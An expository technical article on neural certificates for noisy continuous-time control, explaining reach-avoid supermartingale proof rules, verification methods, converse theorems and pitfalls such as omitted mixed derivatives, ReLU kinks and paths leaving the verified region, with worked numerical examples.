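# When neural certificates for noisy continuous-time control are proofs, and when they are not

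## Noisy continuous-time control and the certificates learned for it

A neural certificate is a function, represented by a trained neural network, that serves as a proof about how a controlled system behaves. It might prove that a balancing robot will, with probability at least 95%, swing upright without spinning out of control from any starting position in an agreed range. The network assigns a number to each state of the system. If those numbers satisfy a short list of inequalities at every state, we can use a theorem to calculate the guaranteed probability from them. The idea comes from control theory and from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of machines and programs instead of testing for them. Certificates are appealing partly because controllers are now often neural networks too, and nobody can establish what such a controller will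 do by reading its weights.

A neural certificate's conditions must hold over a continuum of states and times, but a computer can evaluate them at only finitely many. Whether the certificate is a proof or only a well-fitted function depends on how its makers accounted for the states and times they did not evaluate. The term "verified certificate" can cover several quite different ways of doing this.

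### A system under noise

A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes a state that changes continuously under a deterministic push and random noise. In the usual notation,

dX = f(X, u) dt + g(X) dW,

where X is the state, u the control input, f the drift (the push) and g the diffusion (the strength of the noise). W is a Wiener process, the standard model of accumulated noise: over an interval of length h it changes by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and variance h, independently of everything before. Over a short interval, then, the state moves by about f·h plus g times that random amount. The random amount has a typical size of √h, which for small h is much larger than h itself (0.1 against 0.01 when h is 0.01). The paths are therefore jagged at every scale. Ordinary calculus fails on them, and the calculus that replaces it carries an extra term in the second derivatives.

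Noise can change whether a system is stable, so a stability proof for the noise-free equation does not carry over to the noisy one. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina, 2025) gives the example dX = aX dt + σX dW with a positive. Without noise, the state grows exponentially. Once σ exceeds √(2a), which is about 0.89 for a = 0.4, the noise alone stabilises the system, and the state shrinks to zero with probability one.

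A policy, or controller, is a rule π that maps the current state to the control input, u = π(X). Substituting it into the equation gives a closed-loop SDE with no free input. In one benchmark from Neustroev and colleagues, the state is the angle and angular velocity of an inverted pendulum, a neural network sets the torque, and noise disturbs the angular velocity.

A much smaller system is enough to exhibit most of what can go wrong:

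dX = (X + u) dt + 0.5 dW, with u = −2X.

Without control (u = 0), the state drifts away from zero, faster the further out it is. The controller reverses this drift, giving the closed loop dX = −X dt + 0.5 dW, in which the noise has the same strength everywhere. The start set is |x| ≤ 0.6, the target is |x| ≤ 0.5, and the unsafe set is |x| ≥ 2. Starts inside the target have already succeeded, so the ones of interest are those with 0.5 < |x| ≤ 0.6. The candidate certificate is V(x) = x². To keep the arithmetic short, neither the policy nor the certificate is a neural network here, but a network would have to satisfy the same inequalities.

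### The probability in question

The quantity to bound is the reach-avoid probability, the probability of reaching the target set before entering the unsafe set. *Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the smallest probability, over all start states, that the path is in the target set at some time t without having touched the unsafe set up to t, with no upper limit on t.

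Running the system cannot give this probability. A path that starts at 0.55 and has touched neither 0.5 nor 2 after an hour counts as neither a success nor a failure, and a longer run may still leave it undecided. Such paths are vanishingly rare in the small example, but no number of runs can prove that, because the proof requires an argument about the equation. The start states also form a continuum, so any finite set of runs leaves out nearly all of them. The other direct method is to solve for the probability as a function of the start state. Xue (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, points out that the differential equations are often intractable by analysis, and that in practice people solve discretised versions of them.

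### Energy as a proof

A pendulum with friction suggests a way to avoid the computation. If it is released at rest, 60 degrees from hanging straight down, we can show without calculating its motion that it will never swing over the top. Going over the top takes more energy than the pendulum has at release, and friction never adds any.

A Lyapunov function is a function that plays the role of energy in such arguments. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, describes it as a sort of energy store, lowest at the resting point and decreasing along the paths around it. He also distinguishes the proof rule, a list of requirements that entail the property if some function meets them, from the certificate, a particular function that meets them.

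With noise the argument has to give something up, since a gust of wind can add energy to the pendulum. The requirement weakens from "falls along every path" to "falls on average", and the conclusion weakens from "never" to a bound on a probability. In the form that Kong and colleagues adapt from Neustroev and colleagues, the proof rule for reach-avoid asks for a twice continuously differentiable function V and a number β such that

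- V(x) ≥ 0 at every state in the region of interest;
- V(x) ≤ 1 at every start state;
- V(x) ≥ β at every unsafe state;
- GV(x) < 0 at every state outside the interiors of the target and the unsafe set, where GV, the generator applied to V, is the expected instantaneous rate of change of V along the noisy path.

The reach-avoid probability is then at least 1 − 1/β. A 95% guarantee needs β = 20, so V on the unsafe set must be at least 20 times its upper bound on the start set.

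### Learning the function

The proof rule doesn't show how to find V. Engineers long built such functions by hand, and the best-known algorithms, which use sum-of-squares programming, apply only to polynomial systems. This excludes the sine in the pendulum's equation and most neural policies. A neural network is a more flexible candidate for V, but it must be smooth because GV contains second derivatives. Neustroev and colleagues therefore use hyperbolic tangent and softplus activations, and Kong and colleagues call the common ReLU activation unsuitable because it has a kink.

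Neustroev and colleagues train V by gradient descent on batches of random states. The loss is the sum of V's violations of the inequality that applies at each state, plus a term that keeps the network's weights small. The violation is the excess of V over its upper limit at a start state, the shortfall of V below β at an unsafe state, and the excess of GV over a small negative number at a state in between. Periodically, a verifier checks the inequalities over the whole region, and training resumes if it cannot confirm them. Over five random seeds, the pendulum took an average of 3.2 rounds of verification, and the other benchmark, a two-dimensional geometric Brownian motion (noise proportional to the state), took 11.2.

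This is a version of the learner-verifier loop, which *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) surveys for systems that move in discrete time steps. In that version, the learner adjusts the policy and the certificate together. The verifier returns counterexamples, which are states where an inequality fails, and these are added to the training data. Chatterjee and colleagues note that a new round can produce a worse candidate than the last, so progress is not guaranteed. This does not affect the validity of the final result, because the learner only proposes candidates and the proof depends entirely on the verifier.

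A check is sound if it never accepts a false certificate, though it may reject true ones. Even a check that rejects every certificate is sound, but it is useless. The algorithm of Neustroev and colleagues returns "Yes" or "No". "Yes" means that the probability bound holds, while "No" means only that training ended before any candidate passed, so the policy may still be good.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM2Cert*, split soundness into two requirements: the conditions must imply the property, and the candidate certificate must meet the conditions. In their system, a language model proposes certificates for deterministic dynamics and automated provers check them, but the same two requirements apply to SDEs. A certificate proves nothing about the system if its conditions don't imply the property or haven't been fully checked.

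### From barrier certificates to neural ones

Barrier certificates were first used for deterministic systems, where they separate the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones. Starting in 2004, Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas extended them to systems with noise. Their 2007 journal article, *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*, covers both settings. In the stochastic setting, the certificate gives an upper bound on the probability of entering the unsafe region. Xue credits this work with bringing the method to SDEs. The work did not address whether the system reaches a target, and lower bounds on the probability of reaching one while staying safe received less attention.

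The first neural certificates for stochastic systems were for discrete time. The methods that Chatterjee and colleagues survey learn three related functions: one proves that a system reaches its target with probability one, another bounds the probability of staying safe, and the reach-avoid supermartingale combines the two. A supermartingale is a random process whose expected future value, given the past, never exceeds its present value. The verifier has to bound the network's expected output over the noise in one time step, because no general closed form for it is known. Continuous time avoids this expectation, since GV at a state depends only on the drift, the diffusion and the derivatives of V there, but the verifier must then bound second derivatives of a network.

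Work on neural control of SDEs started with stability. In *Neural Stochastic Control*, Zhang, Zhu and Lin (2022) trained two kinds of stabilising controller. One makes the system converge exponentially but takes long to compute, while the other trains much faster but secures only eventual convergence. Neustroev and colleagues say this work lacked provable guarantees, and present their own, published at AAAI 2025, as the first framework for neural supermartingale certificates in continuous time with formal verification. That claim is best read narrowly, because *FESSNC* (2024) had already set out to train neural controllers for SDEs with "rigorous stability and safety guarantees". Neustroev and colleagues added a learned certificate for reaching, avoiding and staying, with a verifier that checks the whole region rather than a sample of it.

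In February 2026, Kong and colleagues put the verifier's bounds into the training loss and learned the policy and certificate together. They report certificates for systems of up to five dimensions. In their comparison, the earlier method ran out of memory at three dimensions.

In September 2026 Xue showed that a certificate condition for SDEs can be necessary as well as sufficient. If noise acts in every direction, the sets have smooth boundaries, and the true reach-avoid probability strictly exceeds the threshold from every starting state, then a polynomial certificate exists. If a search for a polynomial certificate fails on such a system, it has missed one that exists. The result does not guarantee that gradient descent will find a neural network that works. A month later, *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) addressed a different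 problem, which is that a valid certificate holds only for the equation it was proved for. The paper describes a monitor that raises an alarm when the values of V observed on a deployed system become statistically inconsistent with the expected decrease, with a preset limit on the probability of a false alarm.

### Four things that "verified" can mean

A low training loss is the weakest evidence that a certificate is valid. A loss of zero usually shows only that the constraints hold at the states in the batch, and a small nonzero loss allows violations even there. Kong and colleagues took networks that had received only ordinary training and checked them at a large random sample of states. In every case study, at least one sampled state violated a constraint. Their own loss adds up worst-case bounds over whole regions, so a value of zero does amount to a proof.

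Checking many freshly sampled states after training gives better evidence of the same sort. Cao and colleagues use such a check to discard bad candidates quickly and state that passing it "provides no guarantee". Statistics can make the conclusion more precise, but they don't make it a proof. For the pendulum, Kong and colleagues fitted the last layer of the certificate to a million sampled states and concluded, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, that the inequalities fail on at most 0.0056% of the region, measured by the sampling distribution. Nothing follows about that remainder, and the probability bound holds only if the inequalities hold there too. Turning samples into a proof requires a further fact, such as a limit on how fast the functions can change between samples.

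Simulated runs test the policy but not the certificate, because they don't use V. Kong and colleagues simulated the four systems for which they had trained policy and certificate together, each certified at 95%, and observed a 100% success rate in all four. We would expect this if the certificates were valid, but good policies would produce the same result even if their certificates were invalid.

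Bounds over cells are the only evidence of the four that covers every state. The verifier divides the region into boxes and computes, for each box, bounds on V and GV that hold everywhere inside it. It usually does this by interval bound propagation, which passes the whole box through the network at once. In the small example, x² lies between 0.25 and 0.36 on the cell from 0.5 to 0.6. This bound holds for all of the infinitely many states in the cell, and finitely many cells cover the region. The computation required rises steeply with dimension. The five-dimensional system of Kong and colleagues needed 342,208 cells on average and nearly 32 hours. The check is sound if the cells leave no gap, the computed bounds are correct, and the inequalities are the ones the theorem requires.

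## How inequalities at single states become a bound on a probability

Each inequality in the proof rule concerns a single state, while the guarantee concerns whole random paths of unlimited length. A short argument using all the inequalities connects the two.

In *The Treachery of Certificates*, a June seminar talk, Neustroev (2026) states the rule with two levels, α < β, and a rate ε > 0. V must again be twice continuously differentiable and nonnegative, with V ≤ α on the start set, V ≥ β on the unsafe set, and GV ≤ −ε at every other state outside the target. The guaranteed probability is then 1 − α/β. Dividing V by α gives the form with levels 1 and β that Kong and colleagues use. They require only GV < 0. This is equivalent because GV is continuous and the states where it must be negative form a closed and bounded set, so GV has a largest value there, which can serve as −ε.

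### What noise adds to the rate of change

To find GV at a state x, start the system there, let it run for a short time h, and compare the average value of V afterwards with V(x). GV(x) is the average change divided by h, in the limit as h shrinks to zero. For a state with n coordinates it equals

GV(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ∂V/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ [g(x)g(x)ᵀ]ᵢⱼ ∂²V/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ,

where f is the drift under the fixed policy, and i and j run from 1 to n.

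The first sum is the chain rule of ordinary calculus. The second exists because random steps scale with √h rather than h. In one dimension, the state moves over a short time h by about Δ = f·h + g·√h·Z, where Z is a standard normal variable, and V changes by about V′Δ + ½V″Δ². Without noise, Δ² is proportional to h², so even after division by h it vanishes as h → 0. With noise, Δ² averages about g²h, the same order as the drift's contribution, so the term ½g²V″ remains.

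In the small example, V = x² has V′ = 2x and V″ = 2, so GV = −2x² + 0.25. At x = 0 the drift is zero, but x² rises at an average rate of 0.25 because a move in either direction increases it.

For other functions, such as ln x, the extra term is negative. Neustroev and colleagues compare the noise-free equation dx/dt = x, whose solution grows at rate 1, with dX = X dt + X dW, whose solution x₀·exp(t/2 + W) grows at rate ½. Applying the generator to ln x gives this rate of ½, which is 1 from the drift minus ½ from the noise. For drift aX and noise σX, the same calculation gives a − σ²/2, which is zero at the stabilisation threshold σ = √(2a).

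### Noise that moves two coordinates at once

The matrix ggᵀ shows which coordinates the noise moves together. If each coordinate has its own independent noise, the matrix is diagonal, and only the second derivatives ∂²V/∂xᵢ² contribute. If one gust pushes two coordinates at once, the off-diagonal entries are nonzero and the mixed derivatives also contribute.

Take V = x₁² + x₂² + c·x₁x₂ and a single noise source that moves both coordinates equally, g = (1, 1). All four entries of ggᵀ equal 1. The plain second derivatives are both 2 and the mixed ones are both c, so the noise term is ½(2 + c + c + 2) = 2 + c. A formula without the mixed terms gives 2. This overstates the growth of V when c is negative, which is safe, but understates it when c is positive, so a check that relies on it can accept a false certificate. Suppose the drift is −x and c = 1. The correct generator is −2V + 3, and the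 shortened one is −2V + 2. At a state where V = 1.25, the shortened formula gives a decrease at rate 0.5, while V actually increases at rate 0.5.

The two published frameworks differ in whether the generator includes mixed second derivatives. Neustroev and colleagues give only the diagonal terms, and their appendix computes only the diagonal second derivatives. Kong and colleagues give the full double sum. The omission does no harm in the earlier paper's two benchmarks, because the pendulum's noise enters only the angular velocity and each coordinate of the geometric Brownian motion has its own noise. But a crosswind that both shifts and turns a vehicle would make the shortened formula wrong, and a finer grid of cells would not expose the error, because the verifier would be checking the wrong inequality.

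### The proof

Itô's formula, the chain rule for noisy paths, splits the change of V along a path into an expected part and a fluctuation:

dV(X) = GV(X) dt + ∇V(X)ᵀ g(X) dW.

For the small example this reads d(X²) = (−2X² + 0.25) dt + X dW.

The inequalities limit GV only outside the target and the unsafe set, so the proof follows the path only until τ, the first time that the path enters the target or V reaches β. The path cannot touch the unsafe set before τ, because V is at least β on that set. Freezing the path at τ gives the stopped process M_t = V(X_{t∧τ}), where t∧τ is the smaller of t and τ.

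Averaging Itô's formula over all paths up to t∧τ removes the fluctuation and leaves Dynkin's formula:

E[M_t] = V(x₀) + E[∫ GV(X_s) ds], with the integral running from 0 to t∧τ.

The fluctuation averages to zero because the path stays in a bounded region until τ, and ∇V and g cannot become arbitrarily large there. Now the decrease condition comes in. Since GV ≤ −ε up to τ, the integral is at most −ε times the elapsed time, so

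E[M_t] ≤ V(x₀) − ε·E[t∧τ].

The left side is at least zero because V is nonnegative. Hence E[t∧τ] ≤ V(x₀)/ε for every t, and letting t grow gives E[τ] ≤ V(x₀)/ε. A random time with a finite mean is finite with probability one, so paths that wander forever between the target and the unsafe set have probability zero, which no simulation can establish. The margin ε is essential because a system that never moves has GV = 0 for every V, yet it reaches neither the unsafe set nor the target.

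The same calculation, begun at a later time s, shows that the expected future value of M, given the path up to s, is at most M_s. So M is a supermartingale, and it is nonnegative. Ville's maximal inequality applies to every such process:

P(M ever reaches β) ≤ V(x₀)/β.

This follows from stopping each path when M first reaches β. The average of M over all the stopped paths is at least β times the fraction that reached β, since the others contribute at least zero. That average cannot exceed the starting value V(x₀). The inequality covers every moment of the path, whereas separate bounds at finitely many times would not rule out a path that enters the unsafe set and leaves it between two of those times.

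The path stops with probability one, and V reaches β with probability at most V(x₀)/β, which is at most α/β. If V does not reach β, the path stops in the target without touching the unsafe set, so this happens with probability at least 1 − α/β. The argument assumes that V is smooth enough for Itô's formula and that the path has no other way out of the region where the inequalities hold.

### Why the function is not the supermartingale

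The function V assigns a number to each state, so it is not itself a supermartingale, which is a random process. Constructing a supermartingale from V also requires the dynamics, a record of what is known at each time, and a stopping rule.

The small example shows why the argument must stop the path at the target. The proof rule does not limit GV inside the target, and at x = 0 GV equals +0.25. Because the noise never dies down, an unstopped path keeps leaving the target and eventually reaches |x| = 2 with probability one. If the unstopped V(X) were a supermartingale, the maximal inequality would bound that probability by 9%. The guarantee therefore covers the path only until it first reaches the target. A claim that the system then stays there needs further conditions, and a claim that it stays forever would be false in this example.

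The same function also works with more than one stopping rule. Neustroev points out that one can stop the path when V reaches β or when the state enters the unsafe set, and that both choices give a supermartingale. In the small example, the two rules coincide at β = 4, since x² = 4 exactly at |x| = 2. The level β = 3 is also valid, because V is at least 3 on the unsafe set, but then the first rule stops the path at |x| ≈ 1.73 and the second at |x| = 2. The choice matters when the decrease condition is required only where V ≤ β, as in the work of Neustroev and colleagues. That condition is enough if the path stops at level β, but a path that continued to the unsafe set could pass through states above that level, where V may increase.

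Two repairs from the talk change both the process and the bound. If a network's output falls as low as −c₀, adding c₀ makes it nonnegative but lowers the guarantee to 1 − (α + c₀)/(β + c₀). If GV is positive but never above a constant c, subtracting c·t from the stopped process restores the supermartingale property. The probability of entering the unsafe set by time T is then at most (α + cT)/β, so the safety bound holds only for a limited time and is useless for large T.

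### The small example, solved

On the start set, x² is at most 0.36, and on the unsafe set it is at least 4. Between the target and the unsafe set, GV = −2x² + 0.25 is largest at |x| = 0.5, where it equals −0.25, so ε = 0.25. The guaranteed probability is 1 − 0.36/4 = 0.91, and the mean time until the path stops is at most 0.36/0.25 = 1.44.

In one dimension the exact answer is also within reach, by a method that Xue uses to benchmark his own certificates. Find a function s with Gs = 0. The mean of s along the stopped path then stays constant, so a path from 0.6 that hits 2 before 0.5 with probability p must satisfy

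s(0.6) = p·s(2) + (1 − p)·s(0.5).

For this system, the derivative of s is exp(4x²). Solving for p gives the integral of exp(4x²) from 0.5 to 0.6, about 0.34, divided by its integral from 0.5 to 2, about 575,000. The failure probability is therefore about 6 in 10 million. The certificate's bound of 9% is valid, but it is about 150,000 times the actual probability.

Some of the slack comes from the maximal inequality, which treats V as zero when a path ends in the target, although x² is 0.25 at the target's edge. Subtracting 0.25 from V removes this slack. The new function is negative inside the target, but the proof needs nonnegativity only along the stopped path, which never goes past the edge. More slack comes from x² rising too slowly towards the unsafe set. The function exp(1.9x²) also satisfies all the conditions and rises much faster.

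| Certificate | α | β | Guaranteed probability | Limit on mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.36 | 4 | 0.91 | 1.44 |
| x² − 0.25 | 0.11 | 3.75 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| exp(1.9x²) | 1.98 | 1,998 | 0.999 | 52 |
| Exact values from x = 0.6 | | | 0.9999994 | 0.14 |

The system is the same in every row, so a low guaranteed probability may reflect a poor certificate rather than a poor controller. The exponential certificate gives the best probability, but its limit on time is by far the worst because the certificate decreases very slowly near the target.

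### When a valid certificate must exist

The proof rule guarantees that the property holds if a certificate exists, but not the converse. If a search finds no certificate, the property may be false, the rule may be too strict for this system, or the search may have missed a certificate that exists. A converse theorem, which states that a certificate exists whenever the property holds, rules out the second explanation.

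For the small example, a converse is easy to construct. Let p(x) be the exact failure probability from x and m(x) the mean time until the path stops. Then Gp = 0 and Gm = −1, so V = p + δm satisfies GV = −δ for any small δ > 0. Once V is extended smoothly into the target and the unsafe set and adjusted slightly to stay nonnegative, it gives a bound arbitrarily close to the true probability. The rule itself therefore does not force the bound to be loose in this example. The construction is no way to find a certificate, though, because it requires already knowing p, the probability to be bounded.

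The converse theorems of 2026 rely on discounting. In discrete time, let a path that reaches the target safely after k steps count as γᵏ, with γ slightly below 1, and let a path that fails count as 0. The average v(x) over all paths from x rises to the reach-avoid probability as γ approaches 1. If that probability exceeds a threshold q, some γ below 1 makes v(x) greater than q, and v then satisfies

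- v(x) ≥ q at the start state;
- v(x) ≤ γ·E[v(next state)] at every safe state outside the target;
- v(x) ≤ 1 in the target and v(x) ≤ 0 outside the safe set.

Conversely, any bounded function that satisfies these conditions proves that the probability is at least q. Such a function, unlike V, is high where success is likely. The factor γ serves the same purpose as ε in the rule for V. In a system that never moves, the second condition becomes v ≤ γv, which implies v ≤ 0, so no certificate exists.

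Xue had proved this for a single start state. With infinitely many starts, the required γ might approach 1, so that no single value works for all of them. *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue and Ong, August 2026) shows that this cannot happen if the dynamics are continuous in the state, the safe and target sets are open, the start set is closed and bounded, and the true probability strictly exceeds q at every start. Under the same sequence of disturbances, a path from a slightly shifted start stays close to the original path and enters the open target no later. So v cannot drop abruptly between neighbouring starts, and a common γ exists.

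The factor γ may have to be very close to 1. In the paper's numerical example, simulation put the worst-case probability at about 0.84. With γ = 0.9, the search found no certificate even for a bound of 0.70, but with γ = 0.999 it found one for 0.83. Each step covers only 0.01 units of time, so the drift alone takes about 80 steps to carry the state to the target. With γ = 0.9, a path that takes 80 steps has a weight of only 0.9^80, or about 0.0002.

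Xue and Ong's v may still jump upwards, which makes it a poor model for a neural network. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, September 2026) replaces it with a continuous certificate for a slightly different condition. Xue assumes that the probability of landing in a set after one step becomes small, uniformly over the states, as the set's volume shrinks. Additive noise with a bounded density satisfies this assumption. The inequalities then hold with a margin, so a polynomial that approximates the certificate closely enough satisfies them too.

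Xue's continuous-time theorem, also from September, discounts by exp(−λτ) for a small λ > 0. In their simplest form, its conditions require v ≥ q on the start set, Gv ≥ λv between the target and the unsafe set, v ≤ 1 on the target's edge and v ≤ 0 on the edge of the unsafe set. Under these conditions exp(−λt)·v(X) rises on average until the path stops, so v at the start cannot exceed the probability of success. Because noise acts in every direction, the exact discounted value is twice differentiable, and a polynomial or a neural network with smooth activations can match it and its first two derivatives. The theorem concerns this discounted condition and does not state that a certificate with GV ≤ −ε exists.

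In Xue's first example, the exact worst-case probability is 0.4095, and a polynomial of degree 8 certifies 0.408. In the second, the exact value is 0.9846, and a polynomial of degree 14 certifies 0.98. A search can also fail to find a certificate that exists. With λ = 0.1 in the first example, the search certified 0.3 at degree 8 but not at degree 10, although every polynomial of degree 8 is also a candidate at degree 10. The likely cause is numerical trouble in the solver.

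The continuous-time theorem does not cover either benchmark of Neustroev and colleagues, because the noise does not act in every direction at every state outside the target. The pendulum's noise does not act directly on the angle. In the geometric Brownian motion, the noise on a coordinate vanishes wherever that coordinate is zero, for instance at (0, 50), which lies outside the target. Training still found certificates for both systems. If it had failed, the theorem could not have been used to determine whether the search had missed a certificate or none existed.

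## Assumptions of the theorem that no numerical check tests

The theorem that turns the inequalities into a probability also requires that V be smooth and that the verified region have no unexamined exits. A verifier assumes both conditions without checking them. It evaluates formulas for V and GV, and it returns the same numbers whether or not those formulas describe the process. A conclusion can also claim more than the stopped process supports, for instance that the system stays in the target forever. Even a perfect check of every inequality would not detect these errors.

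### Certificates with kinks

For pure Brownian motion, dX = dW, started at zero, the mean of V(x) = |x| is √(2t/π), which is about 0.80 at t = 1. The mean grows even though GV = 0 at every state except zero, which suggests that it should stay constant. GV is zero at those states because there is no drift, so GV = ½V″, and V is a straight line on either side of zero.

The whole increase comes from the state x = 0. Starting from zero, V rises over a short time h at an average rate of √(2h/π)/h, which is about 80 for h = 0.0001 and about 800 for h = 0.000001. This rate goes to infinity as h goes to 0, so GV(0) is infinite. A random sample of states contains x = 0 with probability zero, and automatic differentiation usually returns 0 for the second derivative of |x| even at x = 0.

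Tanaka's formula extends Itô's formula to functions with kinks. For a level a it reads

|X_t − a| = |X_0 − a| + ∫ sgn(X_s − a) dX_s + L_t,

where the integral runs from 0 to t and L_t is the local time of the path at a. Local time never falls, and it grows only at moments when the path is at a. For Brownian motion it is the time spent within a distance r of a, divided by 2r, in the limit as r shrinks to zero. The integral averages to zero for Brownian motion, so with a = 0 the local time accounts for the entire rise of √(2t/π). If the slope of V jumps by J at a kink, the ordinary formula omits the term ½J·L_t.

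This matters for neural certificates because a network with ReLU activations, which compute max(z, 0), is piecewise linear. Its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the formula for GV loses its noise term altogether. To see the effect, raise the noise in the small example from 0.5 to 2, which gives dX = −X dt + 2 dW, and take

V(x) = 0.001|x| + max(|x| − 0.6, 0).

A small ReLU network can represent this function exactly. V is at most 0.0006 on the start set and at least 1.402 on the unsafe set. Between the target and the unsafe set, the formula gives GV = −0.001|x| up to |x| = 0.6 and −1.001|x| beyond, so GV is never above −0.0005. Every inequality holds except at |x| = 0.6, where GV does not exist. The proof rule gives a guaranteed probability of 99.96%. But the exact method used earlier for the small example gives a failure probability of about 4.5% for a start at 0.6, so the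 guarantee is false. The same V would pass a check, with the same guarantee, if the noise were ten times stronger again.

Only kinks where the slope increases cause this problem. Where the slope decreases, J is negative and the omitted term lowers V. The minimum of several smooth functions is therefore a valid certificate, despite its kinks, if each function satisfies the decrease condition wherever it is smallest or tied for smallest. This argument does not cover the maximum of several smooth functions, because the slope increases at its kinks.

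*Stochastic Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Tayal et al., 2025) applies Tanaka's formula directly to ReLU networks. A control barrier function B is nonnegative only at safe states and restricts the controller to inputs that keep B from falling too fast, so its signs are the reverse of V's. Suppose the network has one hidden layer, in which neuron j computes max(z_j, 0) for a linear function z_j of the state and enters B with output weight c_j. Along a path, each neuron contributes to the change in B c_j times the change in z_j while the neuron is active, plus ½c_j times the local time of z_j at zero. The ordinary formula omits the local-time term. Kinks are harmful in B when their output weights are negative, and in V when they are positive.

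Local time accumulates along a path rather than being a rate at a state, so a bound on GV at individual states cannot replace it. Zhang and colleagues derive separate safety conditions from Tanaka's formula and verify them using the network's piecewise linearity. They tested ReLU and smooth networks on three systems, including an inverted pendulum and a unicycle. Both kinds of network covered a larger safe region than an earlier method that did not use a verifier during training.

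A kink is harmless if the noise never pushes the state across it. In the pendulum benchmark of Neustroev and colleagues, for instance, a kink whose position depends only on the angle would add no local time.

Smooth activations remove the kink, but a steep network has nearly the same shape. The softplus function ln(1 + exp(kz))/k approaches max(z, 0) as k grows. Its slope rises from 0 to 1 for every k, so its second derivative always integrates to 1, concentrated in an interval whose width shrinks like 1/k. If the false certificate above uses softplus with k = 10,000, GV is positive only for |x| between about 0.598 and 0.601, where it peaks near 5,000. A check at the states 0.505, 0.515, 0.525 and so on gives a negative value every time.

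With ReLU, the theorem does not apply, but a verifier cannot detect this by checking the inequality, which holds wherever GV exists. Softplus satisfies the theorem's smoothness assumption but makes the inequality false, so a sound bound on GV over any cell containing 0.6 would expose the violation. For smooth networks, Zhang and colleagues also limit during training how fast the network and its first two derivatives can change, which limits how thin such a strip can be.

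### Paths that leave the verified region

A verifier covers a bounded region, and the proof assumes that the path stops before leaving it. With the controller switched off, the small example becomes dX = X dt + 0.5 dW. If the verifier covers only |x| ≤ 1.4 and V = 2 − x², then V is at least 0.04 throughout the region and at most 2 on the start set, and GV = −2x² − 0.25 is negative everywhere. The region contains no unsafe state, so the requirement V ≥ β on unsafe states holds for any β. Choosing β = 2,000 gives a guaranteed safety probability of 99.9%, even though the drift pushes the state outwards.

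The bound is false even though the inequalities hold, because a path from 0.6 enters the unsafe set before the target with probability 43%. V does fall along these paths, since it is lowest at the edge of the region, where they leave.

Neustroev and colleagues restrict their conditions to a bounded region, which they say is reasonable, for example, when the system is known to stay there with probability one. Their pendulum can leave the region, because its noise has constant strength and can push the angular velocity past any limit from any state. The benchmark marks only two boxes in the corners of the region as unsafe, and the conditions set no lower limit on V along the rest of the edge. The proof counts a path that leaves through the rest of the edge while V is still below β as neither a success nor a failure, and the bound 1 − α/β does not account for it.

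The bound requires that, at each point of the edge, either the path cannot cross or V is at least β. The path cannot cross only if the drift does not point outwards and the noise has no component across the edge. For instance, a coordinate that follows a geometric Brownian motion never crosses zero, so zero can serve as an edge. If there is constant noise across the edge, the path can cross, so V must be at least β there.

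The second assumption can often be settled for a network that has already been trained. Let m be a lower bound on V over the part of the edge that paths can cross. If the proof also stops the path at the edge, every path that fails ends with V at least min(β, m), so the reach-avoid probability is at least 1 − α/min(β, m). If m ≥ β, the original bound stands. In the example with the controller off, m = 0.04 and α = 2, so the bound is negative and gives no guarantee. Computing m requires bounds on V but not on its derivatives, and only for cells along the edge.

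Kong and colleagues include this repair in the problem definition. They place the safe set strictly inside the verified region and declare everything from the boundary of the safe set to the edge of the region unsafe. A continuous path cannot reach the edge without crossing this layer, and V must be at least β throughout it. In the small example, a verified region of |x| ≤ 2.5 would leave a layer between 2 and 2.5 on each side, where V = x² meets the requirement with β = 4.

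Under this definition, leaving the region counts as failure even where the states outside are harmless. For example, a pendulum that briefly spins faster than the region allows and then settles upright counts as a failure. V must also be high along the region's entire boundary, which is a stricter requirement on the network than high values in two corners. A larger region makes harmless exits rarer, but verifying it takes more cells.

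### Staying in the target forever

Neustroev and colleagues also claim a lower bound on the probability that the system stays in the target forever after reaching it. Their rule uses two further levels, α_S < β_S, both below the level α for the start set. The target must contain the states with V ≤ β_S, and GV must be below a negative limit at states in the target with V ≥ α_S. The claimed bound is 1 − α_S/β_S. The rule does not limit GV where V is below α_S.

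This part of the theorem appears to be false. The two counterexamples below do not come from a published source, but each needs only a short calculation.

In the small example, V = x² satisfies the added conditions with β_S = 0.25 and α_S = 0.15. The target is the set where x² ≤ 0.25, and GV = −2x² + 0.25 is at most −0.05 where x² ≥ 0.15. The claimed probability of staying forever is 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.4, but the true probability is zero. For some fixed p > 0, the noise drives the path out of the target within one unit of time with probability at least p from every state in it. The probability of staying inside for n units is therefore at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows. In the long run, the process spends about 16% of its time outside the target.

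The small example does break one of the paper's assumptions, which is that both the drift and the noise vanish at the equilibrium. So consider

dX = X(1 − X²) dt + 0.5X dW,

where both vanish at zero. Let the start set be |x| ≤ 1.6, the target |x| ≤ 1.5 and the unsafe set |x| ≥ 3. With V = x², GV = x²(2.25 − 2x²), which is negative once x² exceeds 1.125. The levels α_S = 1.2, β_S = 2.25, α = 2.56 and β = 9 satisfy every inequality, and the claimed probability of staying is about 0.47. (The paper also requires drift and noise with Lipschitz constants. Continuing the drift as a straight line beyond |x| = 3 meets this requirement without affecting the argument.)

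A path that starts exactly at zero stays there, but paths from every other start move away from zero, because ln|X| grows near zero at an average rate of 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. These paths end up fluctuating around |x| = 1 and spend about 1.2% of the time outside the target in the long run. They keep leaving the target, so there is no finite time after which they stay inside it.

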